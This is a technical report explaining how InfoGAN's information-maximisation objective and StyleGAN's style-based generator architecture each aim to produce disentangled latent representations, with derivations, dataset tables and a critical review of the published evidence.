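# InfoGAN and StyleGAN as benchmarks for disentangled latent representations in generative adversarial networks

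## Generators, latent codes and factors of variation

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learns from a collection of images to make new images of the same kind. Researchers have long hoped that such a network could give each property of an image its own control, so a user could turn a face without changing whose it is, or lengthen the hair without changing the lighting. They call a network with these separate controls disentangled. Two GANs are the usual reference points. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) adds a term to the training objective. StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), keeps the objective unchanged and uses a new design for the network that makes the images.

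### The adversarial game

GAN training is a contest, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared to one between counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image, which may come from the training collection or from the generator, and outputs a probability that the image is real. Both networks train on the same quantity $V$, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

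$$V = \underset{\text{real images } x}{\text{average}} \log D(x) \; + \; \underset{\text{random inputs } z}{\text{average}} \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images a probability near 0. Each round of training first adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$, using a batch of real images and a batch of random inputs. It then draws fresh random inputs and adjusts the generator's weights to lower the second term. The generator is trained only through the gradient that comes back through the discriminator, and never receives a real image. This gradient indicates how to change each of the generator's weights so that the discriminator gives its output a higher probability of being real.

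For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real images and $p_g$ that of generated ones. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this into the training objective and proved that the generator does best exactly when $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$, at which point the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, which real networks don't have. The objective concerns only the distribution of the images and sets no condition on which $z$ should produce which image.

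The list of numbers $z$ is called the latent code, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. The rest of this report is about whether the code has any useful structure.

### Factors of variation

A factor of variation is a property that differs between the images of a dataset. A simple, widely used example is *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a dataset of small black-and-white images generated by program as a "unit test" for disentanglement. Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart in one of 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The dataset contains every combination once, for a total of 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Shape is a discrete factor because its three values have no order and no values between them. Size, rotation and the two positions take evenly spaced values, and researchers treat them as continuous.

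Ideally, a GAN trained on dSprites with a latent code of five numbers would use one number to control shape, another to control scale, and so on for the remaining factors. The usual visual check is a latent traversal, which varies one number from low to high while holding the other four fixed, and shows the resulting images in a row. If that number controls only rotation, the row shows the same heart turning in place. In an entangled generator, the heart might also drift towards a corner, grow, or change into an ellipse as it turns.

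Adversarial training does not prevent entanglement. For example, a generator might use two code numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, to set a shape's horizontal and vertical positions. A second generator could rotate this pair of numbers by 45 degrees and then proceed exactly as the first does. A rotated pair of independent standard normal numbers has the same distribution as the original pair, so both generators make the same images in the same proportions, and no discriminator could score them differently. But in the second generator, changing one number changes both positions, so the shape moves diagonally. Chen and colleagues raised this concern when they wrote that an ordinary GAN may use its noise "in a highly entangled way". They also pointed out that a generator given an extra code can leave it unused and still match the data.

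Karras and colleagues gave another reason to expect entanglement, which is that training data can lack some combinations of factors. If every large heart were deleted from dSprites, the code numbers would still vary freely and independently. The part of latent space where large hearts would have been would then have to produce something else, and the paths along which shape and scale change would have to bend around the gap. Their own example was a set of faces with no long-haired men. They concluded that, with typical datasets, an input code with a fixed distribution cannot be fully disentangled, and they gave StyleGAN a second latent space to address this. The argument barely applies to dSprites as published, where no combination is missing, but it applies much more to photographs.

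Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as disentangled. *Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models with Manifold Topology* (Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict definition, in which the parts of the latent space match the factors one to one. Karras and colleagues described the common goal as a latent space made of linear subspaces that each control one factor. These subspaces may point in any direction. The rotated generator above meets this looser definition, because a diagonal step in its latent space still moves the shape purely sideways, but it fails if each code number has to control one factor. A claim that StyleGAN's directions are disentangled is therefore weaker than the same claim about InfoGAN's individual code numbers.

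### Controlling images and reading them

The generators described so far turn a code into an image, but many uses of disentanglement need the reverse, such as recognizing that a dSprites image shows a heart and estimating its size and rotation. An encoder is a network that estimates the code or the factors behind an image. People often treat success at controlling factors through the code and success at reading them from an image as the same achievement, and existing definitions encourage this. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) describes the most commonly accepted understanding of disentanglement as one in which each learned feature captures one factor, which concerns reading, whereas the definition that Karras and colleagues used concerns control.

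Nie, Karras and colleagues (2020) argued in *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* that a model can be good at identifying the factors of variation in existing images but poor at controlling them in the images it generates. They trained a version of StyleGAN with an encoder on rendered scenes of a robot arm in a kitchen, with labels for 0.1% of the images. They then scored the encoder on identification and the generator on control, using matching scales where 1 is best. To score the generator, they used a separate network, trained on all the labels, to identify the factors in its images. The standard version scored 0.81 for identification and 0.97 for control. When they removed the loss term that ties the generator's images to the code it receives, identification fell to 0.72 and control to 0.13.

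Nie and colleagues also suggested a trade-off between reading and control, but their evidence for it is weaker. Giving one loss term more weight in the encoder's training raised the reading score to 0.88 and lowered the control score to 0.89, but these changes were about as large as the variation between runs. On another dataset, the same change made both scores worse.

The main rival to GANs in this field always comes with an encoder. In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the codes that could have produced it. A decoder, which plays the generator's part, then tries to rebuild the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training raises

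$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

where the first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image and the second charges the encoder for straying from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$. Neither term makes sense without an encoder, so the two networks have to train together. GAN training only ever runs from code to image to discriminator, and no part of it leads back to the code. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one can train an extra network for this, even after the generator has finished training. Chen and colleagues built one into InfoGAN. Karras and colleagues declined to add one to StyleGAN, on the ground that it was no part of the actual solution, and devised scores that do without it.

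That choice makes StyleGAN awkward to compare with VAEs, because most disentanglement scores need an encoder or some other extra model. Zhou and colleagues warned that such scores depend on how the extra model is trained and may favour some families of generator over others. They suspected that this partly explains why model rankings so often change when somebody proposes a new score.

### Mutual information and image quality

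InfoGAN's objective and several of the scores use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where the entropy $H(X)$ measures uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X|Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known.

Each dSprites image shows a square, an ellipse or a heart. If the three are equally likely, the uncertainty about the shape of a random image is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information between a code number and the shape is the amount by which knowing the number reduces this uncertainty. It is 1.58 bits if the shape can always be determined from the number, and 0 if the two are unrelated. If the number identifies only whether the shape is a heart, no uncertainty remains for the third of images that are hearts, and 1 bit remains for the others, which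 are equally likely to be squares or ellipses. The average remaining uncertainty is ⅔ of a bit, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

Scores that compare codes with known factors can use the mutual information between a code number and a factor such as shape. InfoGAN has no labels, so it increases the mutual information between the code and the whole image instead. For example, a code with three equally likely values might place a shape on the left, in the middle or on the right. This code carries 1.58 bits about the image, as much as a code for shape would, but no information about shape. High mutual information with the image therefore ensures that the code has a visible effect, but not that it controls a single factor.

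Most GAN researchers measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) computed it by passing the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and measuring the distance between the means and covariances of the two sets of outputs. A lower FID means a closer match. Because FID depends only on the finished images, the straight and rotated generators described above would get the same value.

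### The datasets

Six datasets recur in the evidence on InfoGAN and StyleGAN. They include dSprites and 3DShapes (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*), which shows a coloured object in a coloured room. For MPI3D, Gondal and colleagues photographed objects on a robotic arm in every combination of seven factors, then rendered the same scenes by computer, once realistically and once in a simplified style. Isaac3D, by Nie and colleagues, shows a robot in a kitchen.

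The other two contain photographs of faces. *CelebA* has pictures of 10,177 celebrities, and its official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 40 yes-or-no attributes for each image. NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ* (FFHQ), which Karras and colleagues introduced with StyleGAN, includes the source, licence and facial landmarks of each photograph, but no factor labels.

| Dataset | Images | Resolution | Are the factors known? |
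|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | 64 × 64 | Yes, 5 |
| 3DShapes | 480,000 | 64 × 64 | Yes, 6 |
| MPI3D | 1,036,800 in each of three versions | up to 512 × 512; experiments mostly use 64 × 64 | Yes, 7 |
| Isaac3D | 737,280 | 512 × 512; 128 × 128 for comparisons with VAEs | Yes, 9 |
| CelebA | 202,599 | 178 × 218 | Partly: 40 yes-or-no attributes |
| FFHQ | 70,000 | 1024 × 1024 | No |

Published counts of factors and images sometimes differ. Matthey and colleagues list a sixth factor for dSprites, colour, which is always white. Nie and colleagues report seven factors for 3DShapes and 640,800 images for MPI3D, while the datasets' creators report six factors for 3DShapes and 1,036,800 images for MPI3D.

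The four datasets with known factors are all complete grids, in which every value of one factor occurs with every value of the others. This allows exact scoring, but it makes them unlike collections of photographs, where some combinations are common, others never occur, and nobody has a full list of the factors. Gondal and colleagues held that CelebA allows only qualitative evaluation, which in practice means looking at traversals. InfoGAN's first tests included CelebA, and StyleGAN's relied on FFHQ and a high-resolution version of CelebA, so neither model became known for results on data with every factor labelled, which is needed to check fully whether the model separates them.

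### Three positions

According to Chen and colleagues, a GAN separates factors when its training objective also rewards high mutual information between a small part of the code and the image.

Karras and colleagues attribute StyleGAN's disentanglement to its architecture. They changed neither the discriminator nor the loss. They argue that a generator that first maps its input to a less constrained latent space will tend to disentangle the factors of variation there, because realistic images are easier to generate from a disentangled representation.

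Others hold that unlabelled images cannot determine the factors without further assumptions. Nie and colleagues, following Locatello and colleagues (2019), describe unsupervised methods as non-identifiable, meaning that repeated runs on the same data may arrive at different codes. Settling on one solution requires either some labels or an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the model or its training rather than the data. Nie and colleagues still think well of InfoGAN and StyleGAN. They regard StyleGAN's architecture as a strong inductive bias, though a bias that suits one dataset may not suit another.

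## Information maximisation as the source of separation: InfoGAN

MNIST is a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. The images vary in the digit shown, its angle and the thickness of its strokes. Chen and colleagues noted that these three factors are obvious and independent of one another, and they wanted a GAN to find them without labels. Their method requires the researcher to specify only what kinds of factor to expect, which for MNIST means one factor with ten possible values and two continuous factors.

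### Noise and code

Chen and colleagues split the generator's input into noise $z$ and a code $c$, the only part they call the "latent code". The noise supplies detail that isn't expected to correspond to nameable factors. The code is a short list of variables $c_1, \dots, c_L$, each meant to control one factor. The researcher chooses a distribution for each variable and samples the variables independently during training. The generator uses both parts to make the image $G(z, c)$. For MNIST, $c$ consists of a ten-way variable, encoded as one 1 and nine 0s, and two numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Together with 62 noise values, these make an input of 74 numbers.

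The split achieves nothing on its own, because an ordinary GAN can leave the code unused. The 62 noise numbers can already supply all the variety the data needs, so the generator could simply multiply every part of $c$ by zero. Its images would then have the same distribution whatever the code, $P_G(x|c) = P_G(x)$, and the mutual information between code and image would be zero. Chen and colleagues ruled out this solution by rewarding the generator for high mutual information:

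$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D, G) - \lambda \, I(c; G(z, c))$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary GAN objective and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The generator is trained to minimise the whole expression, so the minus sign makes the new term a reward. The term does not constrain how the generator uses the noise, which can still be entangled.

The mutual information term does not refer to separate factors, so the case for separation also depends on the code's distribution. Because the variables are independent, training samples every combination of their values, and the discriminator pushes the generator to make a realistic image from each one. Digit type and angle fit this requirement well, since people write every digit at many angles. This is a reason to expect separation, but Chen and colleagues had no proof of it. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) later pointed out in *Where and What?* that objectives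 rewarding informative and independent codes are unaffected by a rotation of the latent axes.

### Deriving the bound

The mutual information cannot be used directly in training because it depends on $P(c|x)$, the probability of each code given a finished image. Computing this probability would require working out, for every possible code, how much of the noise space leads to that exact image. Chen and colleagues instead used a lower bound that Barber and Agakov had proposed in *The IM Algorithm* (2003) for sending information over noisy channels. In those terms, the code is a message, the generator encodes it as an image, and a decoder $Q(c|x)$ estimates the message from the image.

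Write $x$ for the generated image $G(z,c)$. The derivation begins with the definition of mutual information:

$$I(c; x) = H(c) - H(c|x)$$

The conditional entropy $H(c|x)$ is the average of $-\log P(c'|x)$, where $c'$ is a code drawn from the true distribution $P(c|x)$. Substituting this gives

$$I(c; x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}\bigl[\log P(c'|x)\bigr]$$

Now let $Q(c|x)$ be any other distribution over codes, and split $\log P$ into $\log (P/Q) + \log Q$. The average of $\log (P/Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $Q$ is from $P$:

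$$I(c; x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot|x) \,\|\, Q(\cdot|x)\bigr)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}\bigl[\log Q(c'|x)\bigr]$$

This divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller:

$$I(c; x) \geq H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}\bigl[\log Q(c'|x)\bigr]$$

The unknown $P(c|x)$ no longer appears inside the logarithm, but the formula still calls for codes $c'$ drawn from it. Chen and colleagues removed this last obstacle with a short lemma. Suppose that one draws a code $c$, makes an image $x$ from it, and then draws $c'$ from $P(c|x)$. The pair $(c', x)$ has the same joint distribution as the pair $(c, x)$, so any average over one equals the average over the other. Training can therefore use the code that actually went into the image:

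$$L_I(G, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c),\, x \sim G(z,c)}\bigl[\log Q(c|x)\bigr] + H(c) \;\leq\; I(c; x)$$

Barber and Agakov needed no lemma because they averaged over the joint distribution from the start. Every quantity in $L_I$ is now easy to estimate from samples. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that the bound gives a usable estimate only if the entropy $H(c)$ is known. In InfoGAN it is known because the researcher chose the code's distribution. Chen and colleagues kept that distribution fixed and treated $H(c)$ as a constant.

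The derivation discards only the divergence between $P$ and $Q$, so the gap between the bound and the true mutual information is exactly the average of that divergence. The bound is tight if and only if $Q(c|x)$ equals $P(c|x)$ for essentially every image and code, a condition that *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also states when using this bound. For discrete codes, tightness can be checked in practice by comparing $L_I$ with $H(c)$. Mutual information can't exceed $H(c)$, so if $L_I$ reaches $H(c)$, the mutual information must equal $H(c)$ too. Continuous codes have no such upper limit, because an image could in principle reveal a number to any precision.

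A ten-way code with equally likely values has an entropy of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). If $Q$ assigns each category a probability of 0.1 for every image, the average of $\log Q$ is −2.30 and the bound is 0. If $Q$ always assigns the correct category a probability of 0.9, the bound is 2.20, and it reaches 2.30 when that probability is 1. If $Q$ often assigns a high probability to the wrong category, the bound can fall below zero, although mutual information is never negative.

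With the bound in place of the mutual information, the full InfoGAN objective is

$$\min_{G, Q} \max_D \; V(D, G) - \lambda L_I(G, Q)$$

The generator and $Q$ are trained towards the same objective, while the discriminator is still trained against the generator. Improving $Q$ with the generator fixed narrows the gap between the bound and the mutual information, and changing the generator alters the mutual information itself. A reviewer of Chen and colleagues' 2016 NIPS paper described the method more simply as training a GAN together with an extra network that predicts part of the code from the generated image, and asked Chen and colleagues to state this explicitly. Barber and Agakov had shown that maximising their bound also maximises a lower bound on the probability of reconstructing the message correctly, which supports this simpler description.

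### The network Q

$Q$ is a neural network, and in most of the experiments it shares all its convolutional layers, which extract visual features, with the discriminator. For MNIST, both use the same two convolutional layers and a layer of 1,024 units. The discriminator has a single output, while $Q$ has a further layer of 128 units and its own outputs. This sharing makes the extra computation negligible. Chen and colleagues found that $L_I$ always converged faster than the ordinary GAN objectives, and concluded that training InfoGAN takes essentially no more computation than training a GAN.

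For a discrete variable, the last step of $Q$ is a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive probabilities that sum to 1. The term $\log Q(c|x)$ is then the log of the probability that $Q$ gives to the category actually used, as in the training of an ordinary image classifier. For a continuous variable $c_j$, the network outputs the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of a normal distribution, so that

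$$\log Q(c_j|x) = -\frac{(c_j - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} - \log \sigma_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

An exponential function keeps $\sigma_j$ positive. With several continuous variables, $Q$ treats them as independent given the image and adds up their terms. Chen and colleagues call this a factored Gaussian. The true $P(c|x)$ need not have this shape, so the bound may stay loose for continuous codes, but Chen and colleagues found the approximation sufficient in practice. Because the network learns $\sigma_j$, it can represent how precisely an image reveals the code. Fixing $\sigma_j$ reduces the term to a squared error and introduces its own bias.

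In each round of training, $Q$ estimates the codes behind the generated images. The gradient of $L_I$ updates $Q$ and also passes back through the image to update the generator, so that the codes become easier to recover. Real images have no known codes and are not used in this term, although they do influence the layers that $Q$ shares with the discriminator. Chen and colleagues compared the procedure to the wake-sleep algorithm, an older method that alternates between learning from real data in the wake phase and from a model's own samples in the sleep phase. They nicknamed it "Sleep-Sleep" because InfoGAN updates both the generator and $Q$ on generated samples.

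InfoGAN also handles discrete codes easily because it goes from code to image and back to code, whereas in a VAE the training signal has to pass through the code. One NIPS reviewer thought this was the method's main advantage, since it lets researchers choose categorical or uniform codes.

Chen and colleagues described $\lambda$ as easy to tune, but their own settings suggest it was harder than that. They found a value of 1 sufficient for discrete codes and typically used a smaller one with continuous codes, to keep the $\lambda$-weighted term on the same scale as the GAN objective. For images of chairs, however, they set $\lambda$ for the continuous code to 10 in the run where it captured rotation and to 0.05 in the run where it captured width, a 200-fold difference.

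### Handwritten digits

Chen and colleagues first tested whether the generator would use the code at all. They trained InfoGAN on MNIST with a single ten-way code, and the bound quickly rose to about 2.30 nats, its maximum. They plotted the bound over 1,000 iterations for InfoGAN and for an ordinary GAN that received the same kind of code. They also trained a $Q$ network for the ordinary GAN, but did not reward its generator for making the code recoverable. They concluded that the ordinary GAN's images carried little information about the code.

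That conclusion requires an extra assumption, because the lower bound can be low even when mutual information is high, if $Q$ is poor. Chen and colleagues assumed that their $Q$ was expressive enough to rule this out. They also acknowledged that another architecture might use the code without a reward, though they had not seen this happen. Mukherjee, Asnani and colleagues (2018) observed it in *ClusterGAN* when they trained a GAN on MNIST with a ten-way code, very low-variance noise and no additional loss term. Each category came to produce one digit 97% of the time.

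The value of the bound does not show whether the ten categories represent digits, angles or stroke widths. A second experiment, using the full code of one ten-way and two uniform variables, provided evidence that they were digits. Chen and colleagues matched each category to a digit and used the network to classify MNIST digits, with a 5% error rate. Training used no labels, but the matching step requires someone to recognise which digit each category represents.

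In latent traversals, changing the ten-way code usually switched the digit, with occasional confusions such as a 7 in place of a 9, whereas the same change in an ordinary GAN had no clear meaning. One uniform code changed the digits' slant from left to right, and the other changed their width. Besides stretching or rotating the digits, the generator adjusted the thickness and style of their strokes to keep them natural. The digits continued to change meaningfully when Chen and colleagues varied the uniform codes from −2 to 2, twice the range used in training.

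This is the best evidence in the paper, but MNIST suits the method unusually well. A reviewer pointed out that setting the code to ten categories relies on knowing the number of classes, which would often be unknown in practice. The ten digits are also about equally common, as are the ten values of the code, and datasets with unbalanced classes are harder.

Later attempts to repeat the result were less successful. Mukherjee and colleagues ran the original InfoGAN code five times, and in the best run the categories matched the digits for 89% of images. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, reimplemented InfoGAN with settings from the original paper and found that the roles of the codes varied between runs. The continuous codes sometimes changed the digit, and several categories could produce the same digit.

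### Faces, chairs and house numbers

Chen and colleagues applied InfoGAN to four more datasets, choosing a different code for each. Two consist of computer-rendered images, one of faces and one of chairs. The other two are CelebA and Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which contains photographs of digits on buildings, often with parts of neighbouring digits in view.

| Dataset | Code $c$ | Noise numbers | Weight $\lambda$ | Factors shown |
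|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one 10-way, two uniform | 62 | 1 | digit type, rotation, width |
| 3D faces | five uniform | 128 | 0.1 or 0.2 | left–right pose, elevation, lighting, width of face |
| 3D chairs | three or four 20-way, one uniform | 128 | 1 or 2 for discrete codes, 0.05 or 10 for the continuous one | rotation, width |
| SVHN | four 10-way, two or four uniform | 124 | 1 | lighting, neighbouring digits |
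| CelebA | ten 10-way | 128 | 1 | left–right pose, glasses, hair style, emotion |

The code column lists alternatives because the paper's main text and appendix differ. For chairs, the main text gives four discrete codes and the appendix gives three. For SVHN, the main text gives two continuous codes and the appendix gives four. The appendix's total input sizes, 189 numbers for chairs and 168 for SVHN, are consistent with its code counts.

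On the rendered faces, Chen and colleagues found continuous codes that turned the head from side to side, raised or lowered the viewpoint, and moved the light. Another code changed faces smoothly from wide to narrow, although nobody had labelled or deliberately varied face width. They considered this an important advantage over supervised methods, which can only learn factors that somebody has already identified.

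On the chairs, the continuous code captured rotation in one setting and width in another. Changing the rotation code preserved each chair's shape, but the angle each value produced depended on the type of chair, so the same value could show an office chair from the front and an armchair from the side. A person could use the code to turn any chair, but would need to know the chair's type to work out the angle from the code.

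The photographs were a harder test because they rarely show the same object under different conditions. Each digit in SVHN appears under only one lighting condition, yet a continuous code came to control the lighting. A discrete code changed the digits on either side without changing the central one. In CelebA, where no face appears in several poses, a ten-way code came to control head rotation in steps. Other codes changed hair style, roughly from less hair to more, and expression, from stern to happy. Only some values of a ten-way code indicated glasses, so the code matched the factor less closely than it did for digit type in MNIST.

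These results went well beyond those of earlier unsupervised methods. Chen and colleagues knew of only one other that learned disentangled representations, a type of Boltzmann machine that handled only discrete factors and needed exponentially more computation as the number of factors grew. A reviewer named another, from 2015. But the paper shows traversals for only some of the learned factors, two for SVHN and four for CelebA, where the model had ten codes. One reviewer asked to see the effect of every code and asked whether all of them were meaningful.

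### The comparison with DC-IGN

Chen and colleagues chose the faces and chairs to compare InfoGAN with a method that receives help in finding the factors. That method, DC-IGN, is a VAE with a 200-number code, described by Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*. They trained it on batches of images in which only one known property changed, such as a single face under fixed lighting, turning from left to right. While training on that batch, they replaced every code number except the one reserved for left–right pose with its average over the batch, so the pose number alone had to account for the differences between the images.

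DC-IGN needs someone to sort the images into batches and identify which property varies in each, although it is not given the actual angles. Chen and colleagues objected that such groupings are generally unavailable. With these groupings, DC-IGN learned pose, elevation and lighting for faces, and rotation for chairs. InfoGAN learned all of these without them, as well as width in both datasets. Chen and colleagues concluded that its representations were competitive with those of supervised methods.

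The comparison favoured InfoGAN more than this summary suggests. For each factor, Chen and colleagues trained five runs and showed the one that most resembled the supervised results. Choosing that run required knowing which factor to look for, which is a form of supervision, though much lighter than sorting the training images. Chen and colleagues also used separate training settings for pose, elevation and lighting on the faces, and for rotation and width on the chairs. Face width and lighting were the only two factors that came from the same network. The traversals show that InfoGAN can find each of these factors, but not that a single network can separate them all.

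Apart from the error rate on MNIST and the value of the bound, all the evidence Chen and colleagues presented in 2016 consisted of latent traversals judged by eye. Several NIPS reviewers raised this, though most were enthusiastic about the paper. One noticed that the faces in the traversal for left–right pose did not cover the whole range of angles and that a face's identity sometimes changed as it turned. The same reviewer asked for a plot of estimated against true values for the faces and chairs and thought it important to have one before acceptance, but the published paper did not include one. Kulkarni and colleagues had made such plots for DC-IGN's faces, and these showed that the code for pose jumped abruptly where a face looks straight ahead, which traversals could easily miss.

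## Generator design as the source of separation: StyleGAN

InfoGAN relies on a reward in the training objective. For StyleGAN, Karras and colleagues instead changed the generator so that the latent code acts on each layer separately. They argued that this gives separate control over large and small image features.

### From random numbers to styles

An ordinary generator receives $z$ at its first layer, and each later layer receives only the output of the previous layer. StyleGAN first passes $z$ through a mapping network of eight fully connected layers, which turns the 512-dimensional vector $z$ into another 512-dimensional vector, $w$. The $z$ vectors make up the space Z, and the $w$ vectors make up the space W.

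A second network, the synthesis network, makes the image. It has 18 convolutional layers, two at each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024 pixels. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, grids showing how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. The synthesis network starts from a learned constant, 512 feature maps of 4 × 4 values, which is the same for every image.

Differences between images therefore have to enter along the way. At each layer, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns $w$ into a style, which consists of a scale $y_{s,i}$ and a bias $y_{b,i}$ for each feature map $x_i$. The layer applies the style through adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN:

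$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here $\mu(x_i)$ and $\sigma(x_i)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the map's values over all positions in one image. Huang and Belongie introduced AdaIN in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) to give one image the look of another. They reasoned that such statistics carry an image's style. They took the style from an example image, whereas StyleGAN computes it from $w$.

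Finally, StyleGAN adds noise after each convolution. The noise is a new grid of random values, one per pixel, multiplied by a learned factor for each feature map.

Karras and colleagues built this design in steps, starting from an improved version of their earlier Progressive GAN. On FFHQ, adding the mapping network and styles lowered FID from 5.25 to 4.85. They then noticed that the network no longer benefited from receiving the latent code at its first layer, and removing that input left FID almost unchanged at 4.88. Adding noise inputs lowered FID to 4.42. In parallel work, *On Self Modulation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chen, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) also let the latent code adjust the generator's layers, but without a second latent space or noise inputs. This improved results in 124 of 144 settings.

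These gains are in image quality, which is separate from disentanglement. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, removed the mapping network, styles, noise and several training tricks from StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2. FID on FFHQ at 256 × 256 pixels rose from 7.52 to 12.46, but a different loss and a more modern network structure then brought it down to 7.05. They warned that their simplified model lacks dedicated features for disentangled image synthesis. A GAN can therefore match StyleGAN2's image quality without the removed components, so the argument for them has to be based on control over the image.

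### Why a style acts on one convolution

AdaIN replaces a feature map's mean and standard deviation with the bias and scale given by a style. Suppose a map has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and one of its values is 9. Normalisation turns the 9 into 2, and a style with scale 3 and bias 1 turns the 2 into 7. If an earlier style had doubled the whole map, the mean would be 10, the standard deviation 4 and the value 18, but the result would still be 7.

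The scales and biases determine how much each feature map counts in the next convolution. The AdaIN step after that convolution resets the statistics. Karras and colleagues concluded that each style controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it, so changing a few styles should change only certain aspects of the image.

The confinement applies only to the statistics of the maps. A style that strengthens one map relative to another also changes the spatial pattern that comes out of the convolution. Normalisation preserves that pattern, which allows a style in the first layers to determine which way a face is looking.

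Even with normalisation, the network can rely on links between layers, because in ordinary training all the styles of an image come from the same $w$. To discourage this, Karras and colleagues used style mixing. For a given share of the training images, they drew two codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and passed both through the mapping network to get $w_1$ and $w_2$. They then used $w_1$ for the layers before a randomly chosen point and $w_2$ for the layers after it. The discriminator evaluates these mixed images like any others, so the generator has to produce a believable image from unrelated styles.

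Karras et al. tested the effect of mixing latent codes during training by generating images from mixed codes in the finished networks. With two codes per image, FID (lower is better) was 8.22 for a network trained without mixing and 5.11 for one trained with mixing on 90% of images. With four codes, the scores were 17.41 and 9.03. With a single code, the two networks scored nearly the same, 4.42 and 4.40. This is good evidence that training with mixing makes the layers less dependent on one another, but FID does not measure what each layer controls.

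### What styles and noise control

Karras and colleagues generated two faces, A and B, made a third by combining some of B's styles with the rest of A's, and compared the images by eye. They grouped the layers by resolution into coarse (4 × 4 and 8 × 8), middle (16 × 16 and 32 × 32) and fine (64 × 64 and above). They did the same for bedrooms and found that cars behaved in roughly the same way.

| Input | Faces | Bedrooms | Cars |
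|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse styles | pose, face shape, general hair style, eyeglasses | camera viewpoint | roughly as for bedrooms |
| Middle styles | smaller facial features, hair style, eyes open or closed | choice of furniture | roughly as for bedrooms |
| Fine styles | colours and fine texture | colours and small details of materials | roughly as for bedrooms |
| Noise | placement of hairs, stubble, freckles and pores | mainly fabrics | mainly backgrounds and headlamps |

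Layers therefore separate properties by scale, which is coarser than separating them by factor. Pose and eyeglasses are unrelated, but the coarse styles control both, so copying those styles from B transfers both.

Karras and colleagues explained the division between styles and noise by how each one acts. A style multiplies a whole feature map by one number, so it can change pose or lighting coherently across the image. Noise differs at every pixel. If the network used noise to control pose, different parts of the face would have inconsistent poses, and the discriminator would penalise the result. Noise is useful for details whose exact position does not matter. An ordinary generator has to produce this randomness from its own activations, which uses up capacity and often leaves repeating patterns. When Karras and colleagues left the noise out, the generated faces looked featureless and painted.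 Noise in the coarse layers produced large curls of hair, and noise in the fine layers produced small curls and skin pores. The division was less tidy for images of cats, where noise also moved the paws.

The way StyleGAN's noise enters the generator limits what it can affect. InfoGAN also has a noise input for leftover variation, but that noise enters at the first layer with the code and could in principle affect anything.

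In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) checked the sorting by layer against known factors. They trained a version of StyleGAN2 without labels on 10,080 painterly pictures of objects, covering every combination of 20 shapes, 4 illuminations, 7 levels of gloss, 6 colours and 3 painting styles. They then trained an encoder to estimate a separate $w$ for each of the 16 layers, and measured how much information each $w$ carried about each factor once the other factors were known. Shape and illumination appeared in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, painting style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15.

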